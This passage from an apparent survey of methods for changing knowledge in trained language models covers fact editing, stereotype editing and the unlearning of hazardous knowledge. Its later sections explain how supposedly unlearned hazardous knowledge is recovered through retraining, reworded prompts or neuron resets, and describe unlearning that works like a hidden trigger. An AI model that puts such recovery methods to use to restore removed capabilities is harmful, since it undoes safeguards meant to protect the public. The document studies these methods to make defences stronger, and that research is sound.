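With retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for each question and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. Updating a fact means replacing a document, which takes almost no work and is easy to undo. The assistant can also show the user the passage and its date. But every question needs a search and a longer prompt, and the search may return old documents along with new ones.

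Phan and Nguyen tested that situation by giving models one passage from before the Vietnamese reform and one from after it. Small models without knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers 14 to 30% of the time, compared with 0 to 5% for five models that had it. Those five also differed in size or developer, so knowledge of the reform may not explain the whole gap. Still, retrieval may work better when the model's own knowledge is not too old.

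Continued pretraining resumes training on newer text. It needs no list of triples and can teach a model about an event in context. TiC-LM, a 2025 benchmark built from 114 successive crawls of the web, found that continued pretraining could match full retraining on general web text with 2.6 times less computing if developers mixed in older text to prevent forgetting. But a low average loss does not guarantee that the model has learned a particular fact. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* found that models learn little from new documents about rare entities. Tracing an answer back to the document it came from is also hard.

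Editing takes far less compute than continued pretraining. Ma and colleagues timed StableEdit at 0.10 seconds per edit and AlphaEdit at 6.02 seconds. At those speeds, adding the 10,566 pairs of Vietnamese units would take about 18 minutes with StableEdit or 18 hours with AlphaEdit. But an edited answer comes with no source, and edits to the same matrix are hard to undo.

### Do changing facts belong in the weights?

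Sceptics argue that editing doesn't keep a model up to date. In their view, an edit that names a country's new prime minister makes certain words more likely after certain prompts, but doesn't change how the model represents the country and its government. The edit may therefore fail when a user asks for a letter to the prime minister without asking who that is. Most news also doesn't fit into triples of subject, relation and object. Putting a passage in the prompt avoids both problems, since the model can read a whole explanation and reason from it.

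The results on ripple effects and free generation support this view, though not completely. In Ye and colleagues' chat tests, however, edited models often used new facts correctly, so some edits do more than change one response.

Defenders of editing can point out that the worst collapses involved older methods, and that retrieval makes answering every question slower and more expensive. A small model on an offline device may have no up-to-date collection to search. A model that is confident in an old answer may also fail to search for a new one, and editing directly changes the answer it gives without searching.

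When facts change often and a model can search for them, the case against editing is stronger. Even the best editing methods in these tests damage related facts or leave the model giving many wrong answers in free generation, and the damage is hard to detect without extensive testing. Editing makes more sense for correcting a modest number of persistent errors in a model that has to work without search.

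### What deployed systems do

The vast majority of providers do not change a model version's weights after its release, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), and *LLMLagBench* (2025) likewise describes major updates to released models as rare. No major developer has publicly reported using ROME or its successors to keep a deployed assistant current. Instead, developers release new models and let assistants search the web. The 2026 models with stated cutoffs that Li, Wan and colleagues tested came out four to six months after those cutoffs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 came out eight months after its cutoff.

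Developers also give models the current date. According to *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), the chat templates of Llama, Mistral, gpt-oss, Granite and SmolLM3, which format a conversation before the model processes it, can include both the knowledge cutoff and the current date. With some wrong dates, such as 1941 or 3846, Llama models refused to answer or questioned the date so often that their accuracy fell by at least ten points. Even a correct date in the system prompt is often not enough, as the Vietnamese addresses showed. Adding the date to the user's question worked better for most models, and it requires no change to the weights.

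## Editing stereotypes and toxic associations

Unlike an edit to a fact, an edit to a stereotype has no right answer to aim for. It has to change how likely the model is to produce one acceptable sentence rather than another, such as "The nurse said that she was tired" rather than the same sentence with "he", and this bias also affects the model's responses to many other prompts about nurses, hospitals and care work.

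### Treating a stereotype as a fact

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing*, tested methods designed for editing facts on StereoSet pairs for which Llama 2 7B favoured the stereotyped sentence. The prompt for each edit was the sentence up to and including the group's name, and the new answer was the rest of the less stereotyped version. These answers averaged almost ten tokens, compared with one or two for most edited facts, although the two sentences in a pair differ only slightly.

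An edit counted as successful if it made the less stereotyped sentence the more probable one. ROME succeeded on 95.8% of pairs and MEMIT on 94.2%, and both left more than 97% of unrelated predictions unchanged. But an edit passes this test by reversing the model's preference rather than balancing it, so a model that passed on every pair would have a bias score of 0 on those pairs, where a neutral score is 50.

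A stricter test required every paraphrase of the less stereotyped sentence to be more probable than every paraphrase of the stereotyped one. After editing with ROME, this held for only 4.95% of pairs. Yan and colleagues conclude that the edits generalise poorly, but the test is too strict to show this. If a model with no preference ranked three paraphrases of each sentence at random, the three less stereotyped ones would take the top three places 5% of the time, so a neutral model would score about as low as ROME.

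Repeated editing is a clearer problem. After hundreds of consecutive edits, the success rate on previously edited pairs fell to about 40% for every method except SERAC, which stores its edits outside the original weights.

### Bias tracing

Bias tracing adapts causal tracing to preferences. In the version that Yahia and colleagues used, a program runs the model on both sentences of a pair, such as the ones that call Italians lazy and diligent, and computes

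preference = log P(stereotyped) − log P(non-stereotyped)

with each log-probability averaged over the sentence's tokens. As with facts, it then adds noise to the subject, here "Italy" in both sentences, and restores one clean internal state at a time. The recovery is the share of the lost preference that comes back.

For gender in OLMo 2 1B, the average preference was 0.241 in the clean run and 0.145 with noise. Restoring the first block's output at the group term raised the preference to about 0.212, recovering 70% of the difference. The method itself partly explains this large recovery, because restoring a state just after the noise enters undoes most of the noise's effect.

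In the Space Needle example, noise on the subject almost eliminated the correct answer. Here, noise on the group term removed only 40% of the gender preference. Across four base models, it removed 29 to 46% of the gender preference and 54 to 85% of the race preference. Some information about the group may survive the noise, but the model may also give one word a higher probability than the other regardless of which group the sentence is about. If it does, part of the bias measured by the benchmark isn't an association with a group, and editing that association shouldn't remove it.

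Yahia and colleagues then compared base and post-trained versions of OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. At the positions they studied, recovery differed by at most 0.17 between the two versions at any layer. They also copied a clean state from the base model into the post-trained model's corrupted run, and vice versa. At the group term in the first block, this changed recovery by at most 0.024 compared with using the model's own clean state.

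Post-training therefore seems to leave the internal representation of these biases in place. This is less surprising given how little post-training changed the weights. The median cosine similarity between corresponding weight matrices was 0.987 for Llama and above 0.995 for the other two, where 1 means the same direction.

The three model families do not share an obvious place to edit. Restoring the MLP outputs of the first few layers at the group term recovered 59% of the gender preference in Llama's base model, while restoring the attention outputs recovered 1%. The figures were 75% and 78% in Qwen, and 14% and 8% in OLMo.

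### BiasEdit: training an editor to equalise sentences

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, gave up on finding a correct answer and trained the editor to produce balance. Their method follows MEND, in which small networks turn a gradient into a weight change. Each training example has three versions of a sentence: girls tend to be more "soft" than boys, more "determined", or more "fish". The loss is

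KL(P_soft ‖ P_determined) + KL(P_determined ‖ P_soft) + λ · KL(P_fish before ‖ P_fish after)

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first two terms shrink as the model treats the stereotyped and non-stereotyped sentences more alike. The third term, weighted by λ, is the retention loss, which grows if the edit changes the model's predictions on the nonsensical sentence.

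These are the StereoSet results for gender, with the language score showing how often the model preferred meaningful sentences to nonsensical ones:

| Model | Bias score before | Bias score after | Language score before | Language score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.58 | 49.42 | 93.39 | 84.57 |
| Gemma 2B | 69.25 | 48.59 | 94.57 | 89.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.19 | 46.24 | 93.60 | 84.79 |
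| Llama 3 8B | 72.25 | 49.18 | 95.81 | 82.39 |

The bias scores are much closer to 50 than those from the four older de-biasing methods, few of which got Llama or Mistral below 60. Llama now ranks the nonsensical sentence higher in more than one comparison in six, up from about one in 24, although Xu and colleagues describe the effect on language modelling as little to none. Llama's accuracy on BoolQ, a reading test, also fell from 70.0% to 65.2%.

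Without the retention loss, GPT-2 medium still reached a nearly neutral 52.55 on gender, but its language score dropped to 41, below the 50 that random guessing would give.

The test is also easier than it appears. The trained editor receives the test pairs themselves, in batches of up to 64, and the published scores are averages over the resulting edits rather than scores for a single model that is neutral on all 1,292 pairs. Another test replaced the stereotyped words with synonyms, but the unedited models already scored between 45 and 53 on gender, so there was little bias to remove. Mistral's score rose from 48 to 58 after editing. Llama's three scores after editing all match its main results to within 0.01 points, which looks more like a copying error than a real result.

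The layers Xu and colleagues identified by tracing were not the best ones to edit. In GPT-2 medium, tracing identified the lower MLP layers, with a peak at layer 5 for gender. But editing the first three blocks generally damaged language ability more than editing the last three, and all the results in the table come from edits near the top of the model. The researchers suggest that changes to the lower blocks grow as they pass through the later ones.

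### Sparing true differences

A method that makes a model treat men and women alike in every sentence will also affect true statements such as "My mom gave birth to me". In *Editable Fairness*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) aimed to remove unfair associations without affecting such statements. They had GPT-4 write statements about real differences between groups, checked them by hand, and measured how often a de-biased model's prediction matched the original's.

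FAST first searches for the layer that matters most to a bias. It swaps the group, for example from Black people to white people, instead of adding noise, and then restores one layer's original state at a time. It then attaches a small network to the chosen MLP layer, adds the network's output to the layer's own, and trains only that network. The training loss combines the gap between the two groups' probabilities with two penalties, one for changes to the model's other predictions on the same prompts and one for changes to its predictions after a neutral opening such as "Black people are".

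For gender in BERT, the results included:

| Method | StereoSet bias score | True differences kept |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 60.28 | 100% |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | 59.61 | 75.0% |
| INLP, which removes directions that reveal gender | 56.66 | 66.7% |
| ROME, adapted to biases | 60.02 | 97.2% |
| MEMIT, adapted to biases | 59.64 | 93.8% |
| FAST | 51.16 | 95.8% |

ROME and MEMIT kept the true differences largely because they changed so little. Without its two penalties, FAST brought the bias score to 47.92 but kept only 52.4% of the true differences, so the protection depends on the penalties and not just on editing a small part of the model. The protection is also weaker in larger models. In Llama 2 7B, the bias score fell from 66.28 to 55.70, but more than a fifth of the predictions about true differences changed. The test also appears to contain only a few dozen gender statements,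 judging by the steps between the scores.

Localisation worked better here than in BiasEdit. The swaps pointed to BERT's last layer, and attaching the network there gave the best results. Attaching it to the first few layers had little effect on bias, while attaching it to the layers just below the last reduced bias but also lost more true differences. However, BERT makes its prediction directly after the last layer, so a large effect there doesn't prove that the model stores its biases in that layer.

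### BTBR: deleting stereotypes as triples

A model can reject stereotypes when asked about them and still act on them. *BTBR* (Deng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by having Llama 3 8B Instruct answer exam questions while role-playing a member of a particular group, after a prompt containing five stereotyped statements. On college computer science, accuracy was 56.3% in this condition, compared with 61.4% in the neutral condition.

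To choose what to edit, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on a biased dataset, such as posts from a white-supremacist forum, and scored every text x in the dataset:

score(x) = log p_biased copy(x) − log p_original(x)

A high score means the biased copy assigns the text a much higher probability than the original model does. The score helps separate prejudice from ordinary knowledge in the same posts. The researchers converted the 30 highest-scoring texts into triples such as (woman, weak in, computer science) and used MEMIT to replace each object with "none". They edited a single early layer that had worked well in previous experiments, citing Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing is a poor guide to where to edit.

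Accuracy rose to 60.5% in the stereotyped condition and fell slightly to 61.1% in the neutral condition. The gap narrowed to 0.6 percentage points, mainly because the model improved in the stereotyped condition. The model was no more likely to answer "I don't know". When Deng and colleagues edited the whole dataset instead of the selected texts, performance fell sharply.

Some of the statistics are hard to accept. On GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, accuracy in the stereotyped condition rose from 38.49% to 38.67%, a difference of less than one question. The paper reports a p-value of 0.001 for this change, which would make sense only if the researchers had pooled many runs. The computer science result is larger, but it depends on an artificial prompt that primes the model with stereotypes, so the gap may be much smaller in ordinary use.

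Writing stereotypes as triples also has problems. Two annotators judged 86.7% of a sample of triples correct, so roughly one edit in eight may change the wrong thing. One of the paper's examples changes (man, stronger than, woman) to (man, stronger than, none), although the original is true of average physical strength. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that triples can't fully represent complex stereotypes or ones that emerge over a long text.

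### Toxic memories in GPT-2 XL

Some prompts look harmless but lead a model to produce abusive text. Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, traced this behaviour in GPT-2 XL to early MLP layers and edited them. Toxic output on such prompts fell from 62.86% to 28.61%, but perplexity rose from 78.18 to 106.06, meaning the edited model was considerably worse at predicting text.

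Das and colleagues found that random edits to early layers also reduced toxicity, but raised perplexity more than localised edits did. A drop in toxicity after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit hit a toxic memory. Localisation gave a better trade-off between removing toxicity and preserving the rest of the model.

### One formula for image generators

Image generators offer an earlier example of de-biasing and removal by the same method. In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues introduced Unified Concept Editing for models such as Stable Diffusion. These models turn each token of the prompt into a vector c, and cross-attention layers multiply c by matrices to guide the image. The method replaces an original matrix W₀ with the matrix W that minimises

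Σ over edited concepts ‖Wc − v‖² + Σ over preserved concepts ‖Wc − W₀c‖²

This is MEMIT's trade-off between new and old associations, and the solution has the same form. Only the target v depends on the purpose. To erase an artist's style, v is the original output for a neutral term such as "art". To de-bias "doctor", v is the original output for "doctor" plus adjustable amounts of directions such as "male" and "female". A program generates images, counts how many show men and women, and changes the amounts until the proportions match those the editor chose. These proportions are a definite goal, unlike a language model's preference between two sentences.

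Later work focused mostly on erasure. Pham and colleagues soon brought back concepts erased by this and six other methods by searching for new input vectors that produced them. The models could still draw the concepts, although erasure had made them harder to request. To address this, RECE (2024) repeatedly finds such vectors and erases them too, using a similar formula. SPEED (2025) uses AlphaEdit's idea of allowing only changes that leave protected concepts alone.

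### Neutral scores and fair behaviour

Critics of these methods can point out that people don't use language models to rank pairs of ready-made sentences. Xu and colleagues concede that they tested BiasEdit only on such pairs, not on text the model writes. The two kinds of test can give different results. In the OLMo family, post-training barely changed sentence scores but greatly increased the share of women in generated texts.

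Defenders can partly answer this criticism by pointing out that BiasEdit's loss compares the two sentences within each pair, so strong preferences in opposite directions can't cancel out during training, as they can in the final score. They can also point out that BTBR measures accuracy on real questions, which is closer to the behaviour that matters to users. But neither point covers reference letters or hiring recommendations, so a developer who plans to use a model for those would have to test it on them directly.

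An edit for one group can also affect others. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, fine-tuned several small models to reduce only gender and race bias, and found that scores for nationality, religion and physical appearance changed as well. They welcome this as a sign that biases are connected, but the same connection can also cause overcorrection. The overall CrowS-Pairs score of one model, TinyBERT, went from 58.16 to 46.22, so it now slightly favours anti-stereotyped sentences. Lan and colleagues respond that the new score is still closer to the neutral score of 50, but an improved average doesn't rule out new harm to a particular group. Developers therefore need to check the scores for every group, not only the ones they meant to change.

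The objection that de-biasing edits damage true knowledge has the most convincing reply, because Chen and colleagues showed that a suitable penalty can prevent much of the damage. But their test covers only the differences between groups that someone thought to list, and people disagree about which differences belong on the list. Childbirth is easy to include, but "most nurses are women" is both a true statement about many countries and an association that a de-biasing edit is supposed to weaken.

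## Unlearning hazardous knowledge after training

Editing a fact or a stereotype replaces it with something else, such as a new prime minister's name or more equal probabilities for two sentences, but hazardous knowledge has no such replacement. To remove it from a trained model, developers usually train the model against a forget set of texts on the subject and use a retain set to preserve its other knowledge. This often makes the model fail an exam on the subject, but it is much harder to tell whether the knowledge has left the weights.

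### WMDP

A public test can't consist of instructions for making weapons, so researchers test closely related knowledge instead. In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Researchers assume that a model that can't answer them would also be of little help in making weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. In the filtered versions that Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Llama 3.1 8B answered 57.6% of the cybersecurity questions and 64.0% of the biology questions correctly. Unlearning works by this measure if those scores fall to about 25% while the model's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, stays near its original 65.1%.

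Multiple-choice questions test whether a model can pick out a fact, whereas developers mostly worry about a model helping with a whole procedure. A score of 25% is also ambiguous, because a model will get it if the answers are gone from its weights, if any text about hacking disrupts its computation, or if it answers "A" every time.

### The training objectives

Gradient ascent simply makes the forget texts less probable. It minimises

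L_GA = average over forget texts x of log π(x)

where π(x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole text. This loss has no lower limit. Cutting a text's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the loss by 6.9, and cutting it to one in a billion lowers it by another 6.9, so the pressure never lets up. That is how gradient ascent can wreck a model's language ability, as it did in the ZeroUnlearn experiments. Researchers often add ordinary training on the retain set, multiplied by a constant, and call the combination gradient difference.

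Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, slows down as it succeeds. It adapts direct preference optimisation by treating the forget texts as the worse responses, with no better ones to set against them:

L_NPO = −(2/β) · average of log σ(−β log r), with r = π(x) / π_original(x)

Here r is the text's current probability relative to the original model's, σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. Differentiating the loss gives the gradient-ascent gradient for each text, multiplied by

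2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start of training, r is 1, so the factor is 1 and NPO behaves the same as gradient ascent. With β = 0.5, the factor falls to 0.02 once a text has become 10,000 times less probable, so training barely lowers its probability further.

Gradient ascent and NPO act on the model's output probabilities. Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, which Li and colleagues published together with WMDP, acts on the vectors inside the model. A program draws a random direction u before training starts and then minimises, at a chosen layer,

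L_RMU = Σ over forget tokens ‖h − c·u‖² + α Σ over retain tokens ‖h − h₀‖²

The vector h is the model's current vector at a token, and h₀ is the original model's vector at the same token. The constant c sets the length of the target, and α sets the weight of the retain part. The forget part pushes every vector towards a single meaningless point, so later layers receive much the same input whether the text is about a toxin or a computer worm. The retain part keeps the vectors for ordinary text where they were.

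Circuit breaking, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, protects ordinary text in the same way but has no fixed target for the rest:

L_CB = a Σ over forget tokens ReLU(cos(h, h₀)) + b Σ over retain tokens ‖h − h₀‖

ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the loss stops pushing h away from h₀ once the two are at right angles and their cosine is 0. Zou and colleagues designed circuit breaking to interrupt a harmful answer while the model is producing it, a more modest aim than removing knowledge, but the same loss can also be used for unlearning.

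A similar objective, MLP Breaking, applies this kind of loss to the outputs of MLP layers, on the grounds that these layers store facts. It is the only one of these objectives that draws on research into how models store knowledge. Any change that makes the text improbable or moves the vectors satisfies the others. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) points out that gradient ascent takes a new path from the finished weights instead of reversing pretraining, and leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

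### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, begin with a definition of removal. Take the question whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949, pretraining would have produced slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact if the weights it leaves behind would not be predictably different. In symbols,

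I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where θ stands for the weights after pretraining, U for the unlearning process and Y for the true answer. The mutual information I is zero when the weights give no clue to the answer. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They divide a set of facts into two groups so that learning one doesn't help with the other, and unlearn both. Then they retrain the model on one group and test it on the other. With an ordinary relearning test, it is hard to tell whether the model still had a fact or has just learned it again. Here the retraining never includes the tested facts, so if they come back, they must have stayed in the weights.

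They applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B. The facts were dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions and a version of WMDP from which they had removed questions that share information. They considered only models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on knowledge they were supposed to keep. The result is a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

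For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 60%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 52.8%. But a model without any of the facts would still score 25% by guessing, which counts as a recovery rate of 42%. Subtracting those 25 points from both the original and recovered scores gives a recovery rate of 79%, which is still most of the knowledge.

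Stronger unlearning doesn't help much either. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the knowledge to be kept dropped to 25%, retraining still restored high accuracy on the unlearned dates. Unlearning can therefore severely damage a model without removing the facts. This is also evidence against the idea that unlearning fails only because the retain set limits it.

Deeb and Roger got a different result when they fine-tuned a model on randomly generated birth years for invented people and then unlearned those facts. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers it was below 35%, which is probably close to guessing. Facts learned in fine-tuning seem to be stored less firmly in the weights, much as Wen and Zhang found for edited facts. Benchmarks that use such facts can overstate how well an unlearning method removes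 knowledge from pretraining.

Deeb and Roger also tested whether retraining can expose knowledge known to be present by building a model that hides it. They trained the first half of the layers on the birth years, then trained only the second half to withhold some of them. Accuracy on the withheld years was 35%, and retraining on other years raised it to 83%. A low recovery rate isn't proof of removal, however, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest. The test also requires facts that are independent of each other. A skill such as programming can't be divided into such facts, and a laboratory procedure probably can't either.

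### Looking inside unlearned models

Deeb and Roger's evidence is what a model answers after more training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead took public models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and compared each neuron with the same neuron before unlearning. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. A Chinese news report on the research, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the figures.

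Along with the neuron comparison, Shone and Dunlap scored the exam in a different way. Normally, a model sees the question with four lettered options, and its answer is the letter it gives the highest probability. Shone and Dunlap removed the letters and compared the probabilities of the answers' text instead. Some models that scored close to 25% with letters did far better this way. Of the 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

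This doesn't by itself prove that the 14 models kept all that knowledge. Right answers on a multiple-choice test are sometimes more plausibly worded than wrong ones, and questions selected because a model once got them right will include a disproportionate number of these cases. Testing a model trained on data filtered to exclude the material would show how much of the ranking comes from wording alone. The experiments on the models' internal states are stronger evidence that the knowledge remained.

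新智元 describes two mechanisms. One works like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Here the trigger is text about cybersecurity, which disturbs the model's internal computation so that the later layers can't use what they receive. The methods that look most successful on the ordinary exam work this way. Nobody programmed a trigger into them, but the result is unsurprising because a loss like RMU's rewards a large change on forget text and no change on retain text.

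The other mechanism suppresses the answer near the output. Gradient ascent, NPO, its variant SimNPO, and TAR (a method meant to resist tampering) all worked this way. The right answer seems to form partway through the layers and then be suppressed by the last ones. Much of the suppression came from neurons that are active on every kind of text. Unlearning had raised their activation by a factor of 3 to 50, and by several hundred for TAR. This fits the loss functions of gradient ascent and NPO, which are designed only to lower the answer's probability at the output.

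In both cases the change is much simpler than the knowledge it hides. Unlearning had shifted the internal vectors for cybersecurity questions along a common direction. In models from two methods, K-FADE and CUT, cancelling that shift raised the share of questions for which the models ranked the right answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%. If those percentages refer to the same questions as the earlier count, models like these would have been among the nine that seemed to have lost the knowledge, even though they still had it. Failure to rank the right answer first is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge has been removed.

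In several other models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. In the companion study, Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to delete a single fact, for 15 of the 18 facts they tried. The comparison is rough because the counts come from different experiments, but if resetting a few dozen neurons can bring back several answers, those neurons probably control access to the answers rather than store them. Hong and colleagues' finding that unlearning barely changes the parameter vectors that encode a concept supports this interpretation.

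In one example of successful deletion from the companion study, Shone and Dunlap changed the neurons that supported the fact that García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. The model then named Borges, another famous Latin American writer. It had lost the fact but kept the surrounding knowledge, so it gave a plausible wrong answer. Such errors would make a hazardous procedure less useful to an attacker, but a model that made them on ordinary questions would be worse than one that admitted ignorance.

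### When hiding is enough

Knowledge that remains in a model may not matter much if it stays hidden in practice. Deeb and Roger accept that removal is a stronger property than safety requires. Users of a closed model can send prompts but can't access its neurons, so reliably blocking the knowledge might protect against them as well as removing it. Shankar and colleagues similarly distinguish behavioural suppression, in which the model stops giving the answer, from weakening of the internal representation, and both from true forgetting, in which the model matches one trained without the forget set. They consider suppression adequate to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text under standard conditions.

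Nobody can try every prompt. Deeb and Roger cite work in which hand-written prompts got hazardous answers out of an RMU model that had held up well against many automated attacks, and they argue that developers tend to overestimate how robust such a barrier is. In a controlled Microsoft Research study, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) report that changed questions and strategic prompts brought back supposedly forgotten information. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that this happened in up to 84.3% of tests.

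Shankar and colleagues consider true forgetting the minimum standard for hazardous knowledge, and they found that none of the methods they reviewed achieves it. That standard seems too strict for a closed model, where unlearning can be one safeguard among several and the developer can watch for abuse. It seems right for open weights, because once someone has downloaded the model, the developer can't add another safeguard or notice that unlearning has failed.

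### Why the knowledge comes back so easily

Xiao and colleagues attribute the fragility to the directions in which unlearning moves a model's internal vectors. They collected MLP activations of Llama 3.1 8B on a forget set and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the next most variable direction at right angles to it, and so on. The first few directions, called the dominant components, account for the overwhelming majority of the variance, and the many others are called minor components.

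Gradient ascent moved the vectors mainly along the dominant components and left the minor ones largely unchanged. Retraining then reversed the changes along the dominant components, often by more than 90%, and affected the minor ones much less. Other unlearning losses gave the same pattern.

A simplified mathematical model of training predicts both observations. If σ_k² is the variance along component k, the squared change from unlearning is roughly proportional to σ_k², and after T steps of retraining the reversed share is

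recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

If a dominant component has variance 1, a minor one has variance 0.01, and cT is 3, retraining reverses 95% of the change along the dominant component and 3% along the minor one. Unlearning therefore has most of its effect where retraining reverses it fastest. By this formula, a hundred times as much retraining would also reverse 95% of the minor change. Xiao and colleagues argue that even then, changes along minor components are hard to reverse because the gradients along them tend to cancel out across a batch. The derivation assumes that the network responds almost linearly to training and that the retraining data vary mainly along the same directions as the forget set.

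This account may also explain why users can undo unlearning without meaning to. Xiao and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks restored forgotten knowledge. If such tasks share the dominant components, training on them would move the vectors along the same few directions.

Their remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant part of a vector before computing the loss:

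P(h) = h − Σ ⟨h, v_k⟩ v_k

The sum runs over the average direction of the vectors and the top principal components v_k. RMU or MLP Breaking then works on P(h) instead of h. An existing technique called CIR does something similar one step later, by removing dominant components from the gradient before each update. Xiao and colleagues tested the combinations with Deeb and Roger's procedure. These are the results for the cybersecurity questions, where 25% is the level of guessing:

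| Method | MMLU | WMDP-Cyber after unlearning | After retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
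| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

The scores after unlearning differ little between methods, and the differences are misleading. RMU with CIR and MCU has the highest score after unlearning but the lowest of the four RMU versions after retraining. Plain RMU looks successful until retraining brings its score back to within three points of the original.

MCU alone lowers the final score by only 0.7 points with RMU and 3.8 with MLP Breaking, compared with 4.1 and 18.6 for CIR alone. Adding MCU to CIR lowers the score by another 7.2 and 5.6 points, which is not large compared with the uncertainty of up to 5.5 points that Deeb and Roger calculated for their own, similar test. The theory suggests that MCU alone should have a larger effect. A likely reason it doesn't is that a loss confined to minor components can still produce weight changes that affect the dominant ones, as Xiao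 and colleagues acknowledge.

The best combination is still a real improvement. With it, the model scores 31.6% after retraining, only 6.6 points above guessing, whereas the original model scored 32.6 points above. It also barely lowers the MMLU score. Here, diagnosing the model's internals led to a better repair, but the diagnosis concerned the general shape of the representations and did not require finding the layer or neurons that hold a particular fact. MLP Breaking gained more from CIR than RMU did, which would fit the view that MLP layers store facts, but the two losses differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

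### Distilling into fresh weights

MCU is meant to change the old weights more thoroughly, but Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) discard them in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They first tested what perfect unlearning of behaviour would achieve. They trained a small model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and an "oracle" of the same design on the English text alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the difference was close to zero. The model's outputs on such text now showed no more knowledge of Korean than the oracle's.

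But it relearned Korean much faster than the oracle did. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, relearned about as slowly as the oracle. The same thing happened in an arithmetic version, where the skills to forget were multiplication and division. Two models can therefore behave almost identically and still differ in how easily forgotten skills can be recovered from their weights. This is a problem for every unlearning objective defined on outputs and every test based only on answers.

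Distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce another's output probabilities, can make unlearning harder to reverse. Lee and colleagues first applied an ordinary unlearning method and then distilled the result into a student with random weights and the same architecture. The student learned the unlearned model's behaviour without acquiring the knowledge still hidden in that model's weights. Students relearned the removed knowledge far more slowly than models that had only been unlearned, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

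The student's performance is limited by the behaviour it copies. In arithmetic, RMU left its model with 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to forget. MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its predictions evenly on text it should forget, achieved 80% and 1.3%. Distillation therefore worked less well after RMU than after MaxEnt, though still much better than RMU alone.

Training a student from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights only partly:

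θ_student = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

N is random noise and β sets its size. With α at 0, the student keeps the unlearned weights, and with α and β both at 1, it starts from random ones. Distillation then repairs the damage to the student's performance. With this method, called UNDO, a developer can make a model more resistant to relearning by using more compute. At UNDO's strongest setting, the model was as robust as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the compute.

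That makes UNDO far more expensive than RMU or NPO. If the ratio held for Olmo 3's base training, UNDO would take 28 to 38 days and cost roughly $1.4 to $1.8 million. Compared with retraining, it mainly saves on labelling, because Lee and colleagues needed to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data as wanted or unwanted, whereas a perfect filter needs a decision about every document. Developers who already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones could add an unlearning step before distillation at little extra cost.

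The clearest results come from unlearning languages and arithmetic in small models, where it is easy to tell which text belongs to the skill being removed. Lee and colleagues report that UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP. But hazardous biology overlaps with ordinary biology far more than Korean does with English, so a student model that has to copy ordinary biology will have more chances to pick up some hazardous biology too.

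## Keeping hazardous knowledge out by filtering the training data

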